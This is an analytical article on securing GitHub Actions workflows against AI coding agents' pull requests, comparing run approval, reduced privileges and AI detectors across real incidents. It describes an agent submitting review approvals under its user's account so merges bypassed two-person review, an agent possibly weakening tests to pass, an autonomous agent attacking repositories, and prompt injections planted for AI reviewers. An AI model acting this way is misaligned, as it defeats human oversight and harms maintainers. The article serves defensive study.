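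An administrator can try a rule in evaluate mode before enforcing it. For example, a company could spend a week testing a rule that excludes Copilot. Workflows would run as usual, and the administrator could see which runs GitHub would have blocked. If most were ordinary tests that Copilot needed, the company might remove secrets from those workflows instead.

An actor rule doesn't change what a run can reach once it starts. If the rule blocks Copilot, its pull requests get no test results from the blocked workflows, and there is no button to approve the runs. Event rules may be more useful alongside a split workflow. GitHub suggests limiting `workflow_dispatch`, which starts a workflow on request, to maintainers. That could stop an agent whose ordinary runs have few privileges from using a suitable GITHUB_TOKEN to start a privileged workflow.

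### When the tests need credentials

Some projects can't test much without a credential. If the code depends on packages in a company's private registry, even the first build may need a password. GitHub added Dependabot secrets in 2021 in response to the same problem.

When a job needs a credential, the project can often give it a weaker one, such as a registry password that can download packages but not publish them. A thief could still use it to download the company's private packages. If that would be serious, the job should wait for approval. Splitting the workflow then gains the project little if most of its tests are in that job. The approach works best when few tests need credentials and developers don't need the results of those tests after every push.

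### What a run without secrets can still do

A run can be harmful even if it has nothing to steal, as the cryptocurrency miners showed. Mining is less of a concern with Copilot because only people with write access can give it work. But mining is still a good reason to hold some runs in a project that accepts agent pull requests from strangers' forks.

A run without secrets can also produce output that a privileged workflow later relies on. Suppose the `test` job builds the program and uploads it as an artifact, a file that GitHub stores. A malicious test could alter the program before the upload. If the release workflow then publishes that file without rebuilding it, the project would publish the altered program with its real key, even though the test never had access to the key.

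When a workflow starts after another run, GitHub advises treating the earlier run's artifacts as untrusted data. A release workflow can avoid relying on those artifacts by building the program from reviewed code on main. The cache restrictions prevent a similar attack through shared files, but they don't apply to artifacts.

Copilot's change might also weaken a test so that it always passes, and a reviewer might merge the change partly because the test passed. Workflows on main can then run the same code with the project's real credentials. If a project removes the hold and relies on low privileges, nobody has to look at the code until merge approval, so careful review at that point matters more.

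### How many projects limit their workflows

The hold for Copilot is on by default, but projects have to set up most of these other measures themselves, and many haven't. Moazen and colleagues examined 12,915 jobs from popular repositories and found that 46.3% had more permissions than they needed.

*An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) examined workflows from 7,668 Java, Python and C++ projects. It found widespread departures from recommended practice, with permissions among the main gaps. A workflow with no `permissions` section may still be safe, because the project or its organization may have made the token read-only by default. But no one can tell that from the workflow file, and a later change to the default would affect every workflow without the section.

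The largest of these studies is Kubo, Kanei and colleagues (2026), in *Action Required*, which covers 338,812 public repositories. It measures five practices that GitHub recommends:

| Practice | Share of applicable repositories that follow it |
|---|---|
| Keeping text such as pull request titles out of shell commands | 52.9% |
| Pinning outside actions to an exact commit, or to a version tag if GitHub has verified the publisher | 16.2% |
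| Using Dependabot to update actions | 10.7% |
| Naming people to review changes to particular files | 7.1% |
| Running Scorecard, a tool that checks a repository's security | 0.6% |

These figures suggest that publishing good advice isn't enough to get most projects to follow it. More popular repositories didn't follow the recommended practices noticeably better. The figures don't show how many projects use read-only tokens, protected environments or OpenID Connect. Kubo and colleagues left out OpenID Connect because public files don't show which projects should use it.

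Kubo and colleagues also surveyed 102 developers. For most of the practices, the main reason developers gave for not following them was that they didn't know about them. On average, about 47% of those who first learned of a practice from the survey said they would adopt it. When asked what mattered most in choosing security practices, 79.4% included low maintenance among their answers. A split workflow needs some maintenance, because every new test has to go in the right job and every new secret in the right environment.

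### Keeping the limits in place

A project that sets up these limits correctly can still lose them over time. A developer might broaden the token's permissions to fix a failed job and forget to change them back. About 7% of agents' pull requests in Ghaleb's study changed CI configuration, so agents also have many opportunities to weaken the limits.

Release branches can also keep a security weakness in a workflow after developers fix it on the default branch. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied such fixes in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*. Among release branches that contained the workflow, 74.0% still had the weakness, and for excessive permissions the figure was 81.7%. When developers deliberately copied a fix to a release branch, the median delay was 243 days.

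If a developer asks an agent to fix version 1 of a program, the agent's pull request will usually target the release branch for that version. GitHub takes a `pull_request` workflow from the merge of the agent's branch with that release branch, so the run may use an old workflow file that grants a write token. This can happen even if the project restricted the token on main months earlier and turned off the hold because of it.

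Security scanners can help find these weaknesses, but none of the nine that Fares and colleagues ran on 2,722 workflows covered all ten common weaknesses in the study. Scanners that looked for the same weakness also differed in accuracy. Before turning off the hold, an administrator should therefore check the repository's stored secrets and token settings directly, including the workflow files on any release branches where agents will work.

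## The case for letting software choose which runs wait

A project that can't remove the secrets from its tests may not have to hold every run. Most changes are harmless, so someone who approves all of them spends nearly all of that time on harmless code. Software could examine each change first and leave only the suspicious ones for a person. Datadog's *BewAIre detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* says the company's own detector "guides human reviewers to the areas where judgment matters most."

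A project can let runs start by default and have software hold the suspicious ones, or make runs wait by default and have software approve those that look safe. The choice matters most when the software breaks down, because an unexamined run will go ahead if runs start by default but stay held until somebody notices if they wait by default.

### GitHub's automatic hold

In July 2026, GitHub began holding runs that it identifies as potentially malicious. Attackers had been using stolen GitHub credentials to push workflows that steal more credentials. In May, for example, the Megalodon campaign hit more than 5,500 repositories within six hours, SecurityWeek reported.

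GitHub's other holds depend on which account triggers a run, so they miss an attacker using a trusted developer's credential and an agent working through a developer's account. The automatic hold could in principle catch a harmful run from either. But GitHub presents it as a defense against malicious workflows and doesn't mention coding agents. The hold may not catch a harmful test that runs under an unchanged workflow file.

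GitHub applies the hold without any configuration, but only to public repositories on github.com, so companies that keep their code in private repositories or on GitHub Enterprise Server don't get it.

GitHub has not disclosed what it looks for, how suspicious a run must be to be held, or how many false alarms it expects, according to TechRepublic. Secrecy makes the hold harder to evade, since a published rule would tell attackers what to avoid, but it also leaves maintainers unable to judge how much protection they have. Attackers could still learn something by creating their own public repositories and trying different workflows until one starts.

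When GitHub holds a run, TechRepublic advises the approver to check who started it, which permissions it requests and whether it downloads unfamiliar code. It also recommends passing unclear cases to someone else instead of approving them to clear the queue.

### Why approval requires a web session

A suitable token is enough to approve ordinary held runs through GitHub's API. This is convenient, but anyone who has a copy of the token can approve them too.

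GitHub's *Hardening repositories against credential theft* describes attackers who obtain a developer's personal access token and use it to add a malicious workflow to repositories the developer can access. Some set the commit's username to Dependabot's so the change looks routine.

Because GitHub accepts approval of potentially malicious runs only from someone logged in to its website, these attackers can't release their own runs with the stolen token. They would also need a way into the account, such as the developer's password and any second login factor. The rule doesn't help if the attacker has taken over the account or copied a logged-in browser session. GitHub's notice doesn't require the approver to be someone other than the person who pushed the workflow.

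In May 2026, GitHub applied the same idea to npm, the JavaScript package index it runs. If a project opts in to staged publishing, a credential stored in CI can upload a new version, but npm doesn't release it until someone approves it with two-factor authentication. This could prevent a malicious release even if the automatic hold missed the run that stole the credential.

### Software that approves held runs

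Approving an ordinary held run doesn't require a web session, so projects can write software to do it. An early form of this is the Apache workflow that approves a waiting run if the pull request has the label `ci-approved`. A person still makes the decision by adding the label, but the script doesn't check which commit that person looked at, so it would also approve runs on later commits unless someone removed the label.

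TanStack AI, an open-source set of packages for adding AI features to software, went further on August 31, 2026, when it merged a bot that AlemTuzlak had proposed in *ci* (2026). The bot uses Grok 4.6, a model from xAI, to review pull requests and give each a verdict of "reject", "polish" or "ready". It does not run the code it reviews, and maintainers still decide what to merge.

Later that day, AlemTuzlak (2026), in *feat(ci): start AI review from label and approve waiting checks*, proposed letting the bot approve first-time contributors' waiting runs as well:

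1. One of three named maintainers adds the label `ai-review` to a pull request.
2. Grok reviews the change and gives its verdict.
3. A separate program scans the change using fixed rules. It refuses any edit to a workflow file, along with binary files, uses of `pull_request_target`, commands that download a script and execute it at once, and installation scripts that fetch code from the internet.
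4. If the verdict is "ready" and the scan finds nothing, the bot approves the waiting runs through the API and adds the label `secure`.

A maintainer could then get test results before reading the change closely, which is what most reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey wanted.

CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer that the project also uses, found several problems in the first version. The program didn't check who had added the label, so someone outside the group of three might have been able to start the process. It could approve runs even if the contributor had changed a workflow. It could leave the `secure` label in place when approval had failed. The scan detected a download passed to `bash` but missed the same command written as `/bin/bash`.

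Tuzlak's follow-up commit, *fix(ci): require a maintainer to trigger label review*, addressed the check on who added the label and made the program refuse workflow changes. The revised proposal also covers the other two problems. CodeRabbit still rated it high-risk and "unsafe to merge" without further work, partly because the scan was narrow and partly because people outside the group of three could start a review by another route.

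AlemTuzlak stated the main risk: "A false-clean scan would start CI on a bad PR." That could happen fairly easily, because a test that reads the machine's stored settings and sends them away with an ordinary JavaScript web request breaks none of the scan's listed rules. Only Grok's verdict could then keep the run on hold, and Grok has to read text written by the person whose run is waiting, which may include a prompt injection. Isbarov and colleagues showed in experiments that such attacks can make AI reviewers miss security flaws.

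If the bot wrongly approved a first-time contributor's run from a public fork, the damage would be limited, because those runs have little to steal. The bot would be much more dangerous if it approved Copilot's runs. It also needs a personal access token with broad access to the repository, which is one more credential for the project to protect.

AlemTuzlak turned on automatic merging for the proposal the same day, and the project probably merged it, because a later TanStack commit, *feat(ai-review): run auto review as a cron sweep*, removes the label trigger. According to the commit message, the label had never worked for pull requests from forks. GitHub withholds secrets from those runs, so the bot didn't have the keys it needed to contact Grok and GitHub. The label therefore couldn't release the runs it was meant for, although a maintainer could still start a review with a comment.

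The new version reviews open pull requests every 30 minutes. It skips those from bot accounts, so an agent using one gets a review only if a maintainer asks. The message doesn't mention automatic run approval, so it is unclear whether the project kept it. If it did, the bot might now approve runs on pull requests that no maintainer had selected.

### Datadog's screening of pull requests

TanStack hasn't published error rates for its bot. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has published some for BewAIre, the detector it uses on its own code. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues write in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that the company receives nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. BewAIre gives each change to a language model, which classifies it as harmless or malicious and writes a reason. It splits very large changes into pieces and treats the whole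 change as malicious if any piece is classified that way. Security engineers investigate the alerts.

An early prototype flagged more than 10% of harmless changes, which at that volume would mean about 1,000 false alarms a week. Over six months, the team reduced the rate to 0.03%, or about three a week, mostly by improving the instructions and the test examples. The examples included real attacks, simulated attacks and ordinary Datadog pull requests.

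Lamb and colleagues also report that BewAIre classified over 99.3% of a test set correctly. That figure is a poor measure of how many attacks it caught, because when nearly all changes are harmless, a program that called every change harmless would also score very well. A more useful measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malicious changes caught and the share of harmless ones cleared. BewAIre scored over 93.5%, so it must have caught at least 87% of the malicious changes even if it cleared every harmless one.

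The false-alarm rate of 0.03% is harder to interpret. Lamb and colleagues list it among the results for the test set, but that set contained only hundreds of pull requests. A single false alarm would have put the rate above 0.1%. The figure may instead come from the months in which engineers checked BewAIre's alerts on Datadog's live code.

*From single pull requests to full software packages* (Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version. A cheap model screens every change, and a more capable one investigates those that look suspicious. The second model can look up the author's history, examine the project's dependencies and check whether someone added a commit and then quietly reversed it.

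On 690 test changes, the second stage raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false alarms from 17 to none. These figures imply 18 errors before and one after, so the remaining error was a malicious change that BewAIre missed both times. The second stage can't correct such a miss, because it reviews only changes that the first stage flags. For example, the first stage accepted web addresses that closely resembled Datadog's own until the team added a fixed list of lookalikes.

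The test produced no false alarms, but it was small enough that the true rate could still be around 0.4%, or about 40 false alarms a week at Datadog. The results also come from a company that sells the detector and tuned it on its own code, so another project might get worse results. Doutre and colleagues call the system "not foolproof." It detected 95.5% of the packages in a separate collection of malicious software.

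BewAIre raises alerts but does not hold runs. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) gives the times for one malicious pull request in February 2026. The attacker opened it at 5:26:25, the project's CI executed the attacker's command at 5:26:42, and the alert arrived 16 seconds later, at 5:26:58. Holding the run until the verdict would have delayed it by about half a minute, and waiting for a person would probably take far longer.

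### How many held runs would be harmful

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful runs are rare. A hypothetical company has 10,000 runs, five of them harmful. Its detector catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, so on average it holds 4.5 harmful runs and about 100 harmless ones. The approver sees about 104 runs instead of 10,000, and roughly one in 23 is harmful.

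The table shows how the false-alarm rate changes the result. The half runs are averages.

| Arrangement | Harmless runs held | Harmful runs held | Harmful runs that start without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold every run | 9,995 | 5 | 0 |
| Detector wrongly flags 10% | About 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Detector wrongly flags 1% | About 100 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.03% | About 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

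Approving all 10,000 runs at two minutes each would take about 333 hours. With the 1% detector, the approver could spend 20 minutes on each held run and finish in about 35 hours. At 0.03%, most held runs would be harmful, so the approver would have good reason to take each one seriously. At 10%, only about one in 220 held runs would be harmful, and people might well start approving them out of habit.

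The rarity of attacks matters just as much. If only one run in 100,000 were harmful, the detector with a 1% false positive rate would hold about 1,000 harmless runs for each harmful one it would likely catch.

Holding every run doesn't stop all five harmful runs either, since the approver still has to recognize them. If a hurried approver recognizes half, the full hold stops 2.5 on average. If a less hurried approver recognizes 80% of the harmful runs the detector holds, the selective hold stops 3.6, even though the detector misses some. But if the approver would recognize 80% either way, the full hold stops four. Selective holding saves time in any case, but it is safer only if having fewer runs to check makes people noticeably better at checking them.

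### What a missed run costs

The detector in the example misses one harmful run in every 20,000 runs. That run starts immediately, and nobody at the project gets a warning. If it can reach a publishing key, the project may not find out until someone has used the key to release malware. GitGuardian's *GhostAction campaign* reports that malicious workflows leaked 3,325 secrets in a single campaign.

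The average can also give a false sense of security, because misses are unlikely to be spread evenly. An attacker who finds a workflow that the detector doesn't flag can use it in thousands of repositories. Even with a 90% catch rate on old attacks, the detector might then catch every harmful run for months and miss all five in the week of an attack.

Software that approves held runs can make the same mistake, and a label such as TanStack's `secure` could make it worse. The label means only that the AI review and the scan found no problem, but a maintainer who sees it might read the change less carefully before merging.

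A malicious run that the software fails to hold does less harm when there is little for it to steal, so a project should move any publishing key out of its test jobs before letting software decide which runs wait.

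## Which recorded attacks a hold would have stopped

A hold can stop an attack only if GitHub applies it to the run the attacker needs and the approver then refuses. Several well-documented thefts took place between August 2025 and May 2026. GitHub's approval setting would have prevented none of the major losses, even if every approver had recognized the malicious change, because it didn't cover the runs the attackers used.

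### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about 6 million installs a week. On August 21, 2025, its developers merged a workflow that checked pull request titles. It used `pull_request_target` and pasted the title into a shell command, so a stranger could run commands by opening a pull request. Someone pointed this out on X that evening, and the team removed the workflow from the main branch the next afternoon.

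However, the workflow was still on some older branches. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), which reproduces the Nx team's advisory, gives the rest of the timeline. On August 24, an attacker opened a pull request that the team believes targeted one of those branches. The title check had no secrets, but its GITHUB_TOKEN could write to the repository. The attacker apparently used that token to start the project's publishing workflow with an altered script, which sent away the npm publishing key.

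Two days later, the attacker used the key to release malicious versions of Nx and related packages. They were available for about four hours and searched for credentials on the computers of people who installed them. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), the malware put what it found in public repositories under the victims' accounts. Anyone could download the data for about eight hours before GitHub disabled those repositories.

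GitHub didn't hold these runs for approval, so nobody at Nx had a chance to refuse them. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), Nx's own account of the attack, explains that `pull_request_target` bypasses the usual restrictions on outside contributors. The attacker started the publishing workflow through `workflow_dispatch`, which GitHub doesn't hold either.

A read-only token would have prevented the theft. The attacker could still have run commands in the title check, but couldn't have used the check's token to start the publishing workflow. GitHub made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023 but didn't change existing ones, and Nx still had the older setting.

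Nx has since replaced its stored npm key with trusted publishing, and a person now has to approve each release. It also requires approval for workflow runs from all outside contributors, not just first-time contributors as before. According to the advisory, this is meant to block workflows the team doesn't know about. The approval requirement would not have stopped this attack, though it is a sensible precaution against strangers who rewrite a workflow file. GitHub closed the route through older branches on December 8, 2025.

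Automatic detection might have limited the damage. About 49 hours passed between the run that exposed the key and the first malicious release. The team learned of the pull request only afterward, from GitHub's audit logs, and by then it had been deleted. An alert on August 24 would have left time to replace the key.

### hackerbot-claw, February and March 2026

Between February 21 and March 2, 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven public repositories. Its profile described it as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) went through the build logs for each target. Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, a company that sells protection for GitHub Actions.

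By StepSecurity's final count, the attacker compromised five of the seven projects. The same article gives the number where the attacker's code ran as "at least 4" in one place and "at least 6" in another. The higher figure probably includes RustPython, a Python interpreter, where the attacker's command started but failed. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* also gives five of seven. Hamsen and colleagues found 16 pull requests across nine repositories in the account's activity log, so the attacker tried more projects than StepSecurity examined.

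| Project | What started the run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy, a security scanner | `pull_request_target` | The attacker stole a personal access token and took over the repository |
| awesome-go, a list of software written in Go | `pull_request_target` | The attacker stole a GITHUB_TOKEN with write access |
| RustPython | `pull_request_target` | The attacker's command started but failed |
| ambient-code/platform | `pull_request_target` | An AI reviewer refused the attacker's instructions |
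| Akri, a cloud software project | A comment on the pull request | The attacker's code ran |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | A comment on the pull request | The attacker's code probably ran |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | A comment on the pull request | The attacker's code ran and pushed a harmless commit |

GitHub's approval setting covers neither `pull_request_target` nor comments of this kind, so it would not have delayed any of the seven. The Open Source Security Foundation still recommended maintainer approval for outside contributors' workflows in its advice on the campaign. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, also told projects to avoid `pull_request_target` and to check who can start a workflow, two measures that address the ways this attacker got in.

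Trivy suffered the worst loss. Nineteen minutes after the workflow ran, the attacker used the stolen token to push a commit directly to the repository, then made the repository private, deleted 178 releases and uploaded a suspicious version of Trivy's editor extension to a public marketplace. Merge approval didn't help, because the token allowed the attacker to skip pull requests. If the workflow had run without that token, the attacker couldn't have taken over the repository this way.

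Datadog had set up the other two controls: reduced privileges and automatic detection. The workflow the attacker exploited could write to the repository, but Datadog's organization-wide rules protected the main branch and release tags and prevented workflows from approving pull requests. The attacker pushed one harmless commit to a new branch. Hamsen and colleagues found that no secrets were exposed.

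BewAIre's first alert came seconds too late to stop the attacker's first command, which failed anyway. The second pull request arrived more than 17 minutes later, and its command worked. An engineer could have prevented that by disabling the workflow right after the first alert. Datadog merged a fix about eleven hours after the alert, a quick response for a security team but far too slow to stop the second attempt. Software that could hold the run would not have needed an engineer to be available.

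Datadog's *The case for GitHub Actions security after recent supply chain attacks* (2026) says the company's controls stopped the attack from succeeding, whereas Hamsen and colleagues write that the attacker successfully exploited one workflow. The second description is more precise because the attacker's code did run, although it could do little.

### prt-scan, March and April 2026

Another attacker began looking for projects that misused `pull_request_target` nine days after hackerbot-claw's last known attack. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* attributes well over 500 malicious pull requests to this attacker, who used six GitHub accounts between March 11 and April 3, 2026. The last account opened more than 475 of them in 26 hours. Wiz believes the attacker used AI to adapt the later pull requests to each project's programming language.

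Wiz analyzed more than 450 attempts and found that under 10% succeeded, which still meant dozens of compromises. Most victims were small hobby projects that exposed only temporary GitHub credentials. Wiz confirmed that the attacker stole some credentials for Amazon's cloud, Cloudflare and Netlify. The attacker also compromised at least two npm packages.

*prt-scan*, by the security company SafeDep, has lower figures because it mainly covers the last account. SafeDep counted 256 pull requests, investigated the four riskiest cases in detail and confirmed one compromise. The compromised project was a plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian. Its workflow used `pull_request_target` and ran the pull request's code with a personal access token available. A community member noticed the pull request and the maintainer closed it, but the run had already finished.

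Merge approval did not stop the campaign from exposing credentials, even though no project merged any of the 256 pull requests.

SafeDep also found that the automated reviewers CodeRabbit, Sourcery AI and Qodo recognized the attack, while Codacy reported no issues and a bot called gstraccini approved the pull request. Detection software could therefore have helped some projects, but only if it had held the run until the review was complete, because a warning posted as a comment doesn't delay the run.

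### Which approval gates Wiz meant

Wiz's explanation of why the attacker failed seems to support the hold. Wiz names six larger projects that blocked the attack: Sentry, OpenSearch, IPFS, NixOS, Jina AI and recharts. It credits a combination of "first-time contributor approval gates", workflows that only certain users can start, and workflows that run only when particular files change. Wiz concludes that contributor approval requirements in particular are effective at protecting high-profile repositories.

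This is hard to reconcile with GitHub's documentation, which exempts `pull_request_target` workflows from the approval settings. The exemption was already in place when prt-scan began, since Strumpflohner had described it six months earlier, in September 2025.

GitHub may have held other runs on the same pull requests. A project might run its tests under `pull_request` and use `pull_request_target` only to add labels. When the attacker's new account opened a pull request, the tests would wait for approval, and the hold would appear to have blocked the attack. In that case the hold saved some computing time, but GitHub's limits on forks protected the credentials.

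Wiz may instead have meant environments with required reviewers. DVC, a data management tools project, describes using such an environment to run privileged tests on outsiders' pull requests. Someone the project trusts has to approve each run, even though the trigger is `pull_request_target`. A gate like this could have protected real secrets. However, DVC's gate applies to all external contributors, while Wiz specifically mentions first-time ones.

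Labels can also serve as a hold. Some projects run privileged tests only after a maintainer adds a label such as "safe to test". The attacker tried to add these labels automatically, and SafeDep warns that this defeats what many projects consider their main defense. Wiz thinks it would hardly ever work, since the attacker would already need a token with write access. Wiz is probably right about projects with one privileged workflow, but if a project has two, the attacker might get a token from the one that doesn't require a label and use it to label the pull request for the other.

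Wiz may instead have assumed that the approval setting covers every workflow. Cloud Posse, which had long required approval for pull request workflows, came close to the same mistake. Its *Security Update* explains why the company removed a workflow that used `pull_request_target` after an outside researcher reported the problem, and warns that "it is easy to assume that protection applies universally."

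Wiz does not say which control was involved at each of the six projects, but the projects' run records could show this. A `pull_request` run marked `action_required` would point to GitHub's ordinary hold, while a job waiting for an environment would point to required reviewers. Without those records, prt-scan is not good evidence that GitHub's approval setting protected anybody's secrets.

Many of the attempts would have failed without a gate, so the low success rate isn't good evidence for the gate either. Wiz found that the attacker often put the wrong kind of file in a project, such as a Rust build file in a Python library, and tried to do things that the stolen tokens didn't permit.

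### Attacks with stolen credentials

In other attacks in 2026, the attackers already had credentials that projects trusted. In March, a group called TeamPCP used compromised credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy and KICS, two security scanners that many projects run in their workflows. It also released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package for working with language models. Datadog explains that the group moved the scanners' existing version tags to the malicious code. Any workflow that used one of those tags could then download and run it.

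A hold on pull requests would have done little to protect the projects that ran these scanners. Their workflow files still named the same version, so the "Files changed" tab would have shown nothing unusual. If Copilot had opened a pull request that week to fix a spelling mistake, a careful approver would have seen one corrected word and released the run, which would then have executed the compromised scanner.

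Projects that pinned the scanners to an exact commit were safe from the moved tags, but Datadog found that 71% of organizations pin none of their actions this way. Giving the scanning job fewer secrets would also have reduced what the attackers could take. Software that screens only a project's own pull requests would have missed the attack, but software that checks new releases of actions might have caught it.

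Trivy had also lost a token to hackerbot-claw weeks earlier. Datadog doesn't connect the two incidents. But Okta, which sells login and identity software, notes that the credentials TeamPCP stole could be used in further attacks on organizations that haven't replaced them. One unapproved run can therefore cause losses long after the project has fixed the workflow.

The Megalodon campaign was larger but simpler. SecurityWeek's *Over 5,500 GitHub Repositories Infected in ‘Megalodon’ Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attackers pushed more than 5,700 malicious commits on May 18, 2026. In some repositories, they added a workflow that would run on every push and pull request. According to StepSecurity, they targeted repositories with weak branch protection and wrote the workflows to steal cloud credentials, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and API tokens.

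The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock traced the campaign to GitHub credentials stolen by malware on infected computers. GitHub treated the attackers as users with write access, so their runs needed no approval. Even if a project had held the runs from every push, an attacker whose stolen token had the right permissions could have approved them through the API.

Stricter branch rules might have kept Megalodon's malicious workflows off the main branch. Storing secrets in an environment that required approval would have been safer still. Two months later, GitHub introduced its automatic hold for attacks of this type. The hold might have caught some of Megalodon's runs, but GitHub hasn't published a test of it against the campaign.

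### The incidents against three controls

In this table, "run approval" means GitHub's ordinary hold for outside contributors, set to its strictest level. "Reduced privileges" means read-only tokens and no secrets except in jobs that need them. "Automatic detection" means software that examines changes or workflow runs and can hold a run or alert someone.

| Incident | Run approval | Reduced privileges | Automatic detection |
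|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Would not: GitHub exempts the trigger | Would have stopped the theft of the publishing key | Might have: the attacker waited two days to use the key |
| hackerbot-claw, February–March 2026 | Would not: all seven projects' runs started through exempt events | Would have stopped the Trivy takeover, though not the attacker's code from running | Might have: Datadog got an alert before the successful attempt |
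| prt-scan, March–April 2026 | Would not: the thefts relied on an exempt trigger | Might have: some tests needed the credentials that the attacker stole | Might have: three of five automated reviewers recognized the attack |
| TeamPCP, March 2026 | Would not: the attackers changed software that workflows already used | Might have: victims would have had less to lose | Might have, if it checked new releases of actions |
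| Megalodon, May 2026 | Would not: the attackers had write access | Might have, if secrets were in protected environments | Might have: GitHub later built a hold for such attacks |

The entries for reduced privileges and automatic detection are partly guesses. The results for reduced privileges are the most certain because GitHub enforces the limits the same way whether or not anybody recognizes an attack. Detection results depend on which program is used and how quickly somebody responds to its alerts.

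The hold looks very bad in the run approval column, mainly because of which events GitHub chose to cover. If GitHub had also held outsiders' `pull_request_target` and comment runs, a careful approver who looked beyond the changed files might have stopped Nx, hackerbot-claw and much of prt-scan. At Nx, the harmful text was in the pull request's title. At Microsoft and RustPython, the attacker put it in the branch name and made only trivial edits to the files, including a one-character change in Microsoft's project.

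The record of incidents is also biased, because when a maintainer declines to approve a suspicious run and closes the pull request, there is usually no theft for a security company to investigate. Attackers also have little reason to attempt theft through ordinary `pull_request` runs from forks, which have access to almost nothing valuable. The hold could have prevented a lot of cryptocurrency mining since 2021 without appearing in any of these accounts.

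### Thefts through a team's own agent

The attackers in these cases were outsiders or had stolen credentials. None of the cited sources records a theft through a workflow run on a pull request from a team's own coding agent. That is weak evidence that such thefts don't happen, because most of the sources cover particular campaigns rather than listing every theft. A team might also discover that a key was stolen without tracing the theft to a test in an agent's pull request.

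Even so, the absence of known cases should make supporters of a full hold more cautious about calling the problem urgent. Runs from most agents other than Copilot can already start immediately with access to the project's secrets. If attackers were regularly stealing keys this way, some cases would probably have come to light by now.

The closest recorded cases are hackerbot-claw's attempts to manipulate AI tools that projects ran in their workflows. At ambient-code, the attacker twice replaced the instructions for a Claude-based reviewer. Claude refused both times and warned the maintainers not to merge. At Datadog, the attacker opened two issues with instructions for the AI tool that assigns new issues to teams, including one to change the file that lists who must review the code. The tool ignored both.

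These four refusals are encouraging, but they don't show that an agent will always refuse. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of getting a prompt injection past Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, and a 40.7% chance with the older Sonnet 4.5. Both tools also had limited permissions, so an attacker would have gained little even by succeeding. An attacker would gain more from a coding agent whose pull requests run with a publishing key.

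## Whether the approver examines the change, and what that is worth

Even when GitHub holds the right run, the approver can release it without opening the "Files changed" tab. GitHub only asks people to inspect Copilot's changes first, especially edits to workflow files.

Researchers have mostly studied attention in two related decisions, approving a merge and answering a permission prompt. A permission prompt is a request that a coding agent shows its user before it runs a command or takes some other action.

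### What the 61.4% figure counts

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 84% had no recorded human review: 61.4% had no recorded review from anyone, human or AI, and another 7,625 were reviewed only by AI tools. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites this study but mistakenly gives 61.4% as the share with no recorded human review.

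In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, humans took part in reviewing similar shares of each, 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the people's. These figures may be too low, because maintainers can read a change and merge it without commenting, which Duma and colleagues had to count as no review. But 28% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, so a comment doesn't always mean that somebody evaluated the code.

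*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found a larger difference, with no review comments on 50.2% of agents' pull requests, compared with 37.9% of people's. The share of agents' work that got a review was rising, but the reviewer was most often just the person who had invoked the agent. GitHub lets that person approve Copilot's runs.

Human review can also become less common and less thorough as the amount of code grows. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests at a software company that wanted to double its engineers' output with AI. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled. AI-authored pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review, which suggests that reviewers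 were short of time for all pull requests.

The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes afterward. In open-source projects, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.7% of merged agent pull requests needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of those written by people. Neither result is much evidence about stolen keys, because code that steals a key can otherwise work correctly.

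### Approvals that agents submitted

A review recorded as human may also have been written by an agent. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at 283 agent pull requests in crewAI, an open-source project. On 220 of them, the maintainer's account had posted a review with a note that AI agents wrote it.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a similar problem with approvals at Bashi AI, a London financial technology startup. Manji, the technical lead of its three-person engineering team, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, all using Manji's own GitHub account. The team required each change to its main branch to be approved from an account other than the author's, partly as evidence for a security audit.

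The study covers all 786 pull requests merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026. Manji searched the saved transcripts of the agent sessions for commands that approved or merged pull requests, then matched those commands to GitHub's records. The transcripts cover the whole period after the team began working under the approval rule on September 28, though administrators switched the rule off for some merges until October 3.

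| Measure, excluding the dependency bot's pull requests | Result |
|---|---|
| Pull requests approved through Manji's account from September 28 | 86, and an agent session submitted the approval for all of them |
| Merges through Manji's account from September 28 | 317, of which agents or their scripts carried out at least 310 |
| Merges into main from October 3 | 263, all with a valid approval from a second account |
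| Merges into main from October 3 that relied only on an approval submitted by an agent | 71, or 27% |

Manji had decided some of the 71 merges and had a session pass the approval on, but left others to the agents and kept no record of which were which, so the 71 can't all be counted as merges that no person decided on. GitHub recorded them all as ordinary approvals by the technical lead. The engineers' accounts approved the other 192, but Manji didn't have the transcripts from their machines, so agents may have submitted some of those approvals too.

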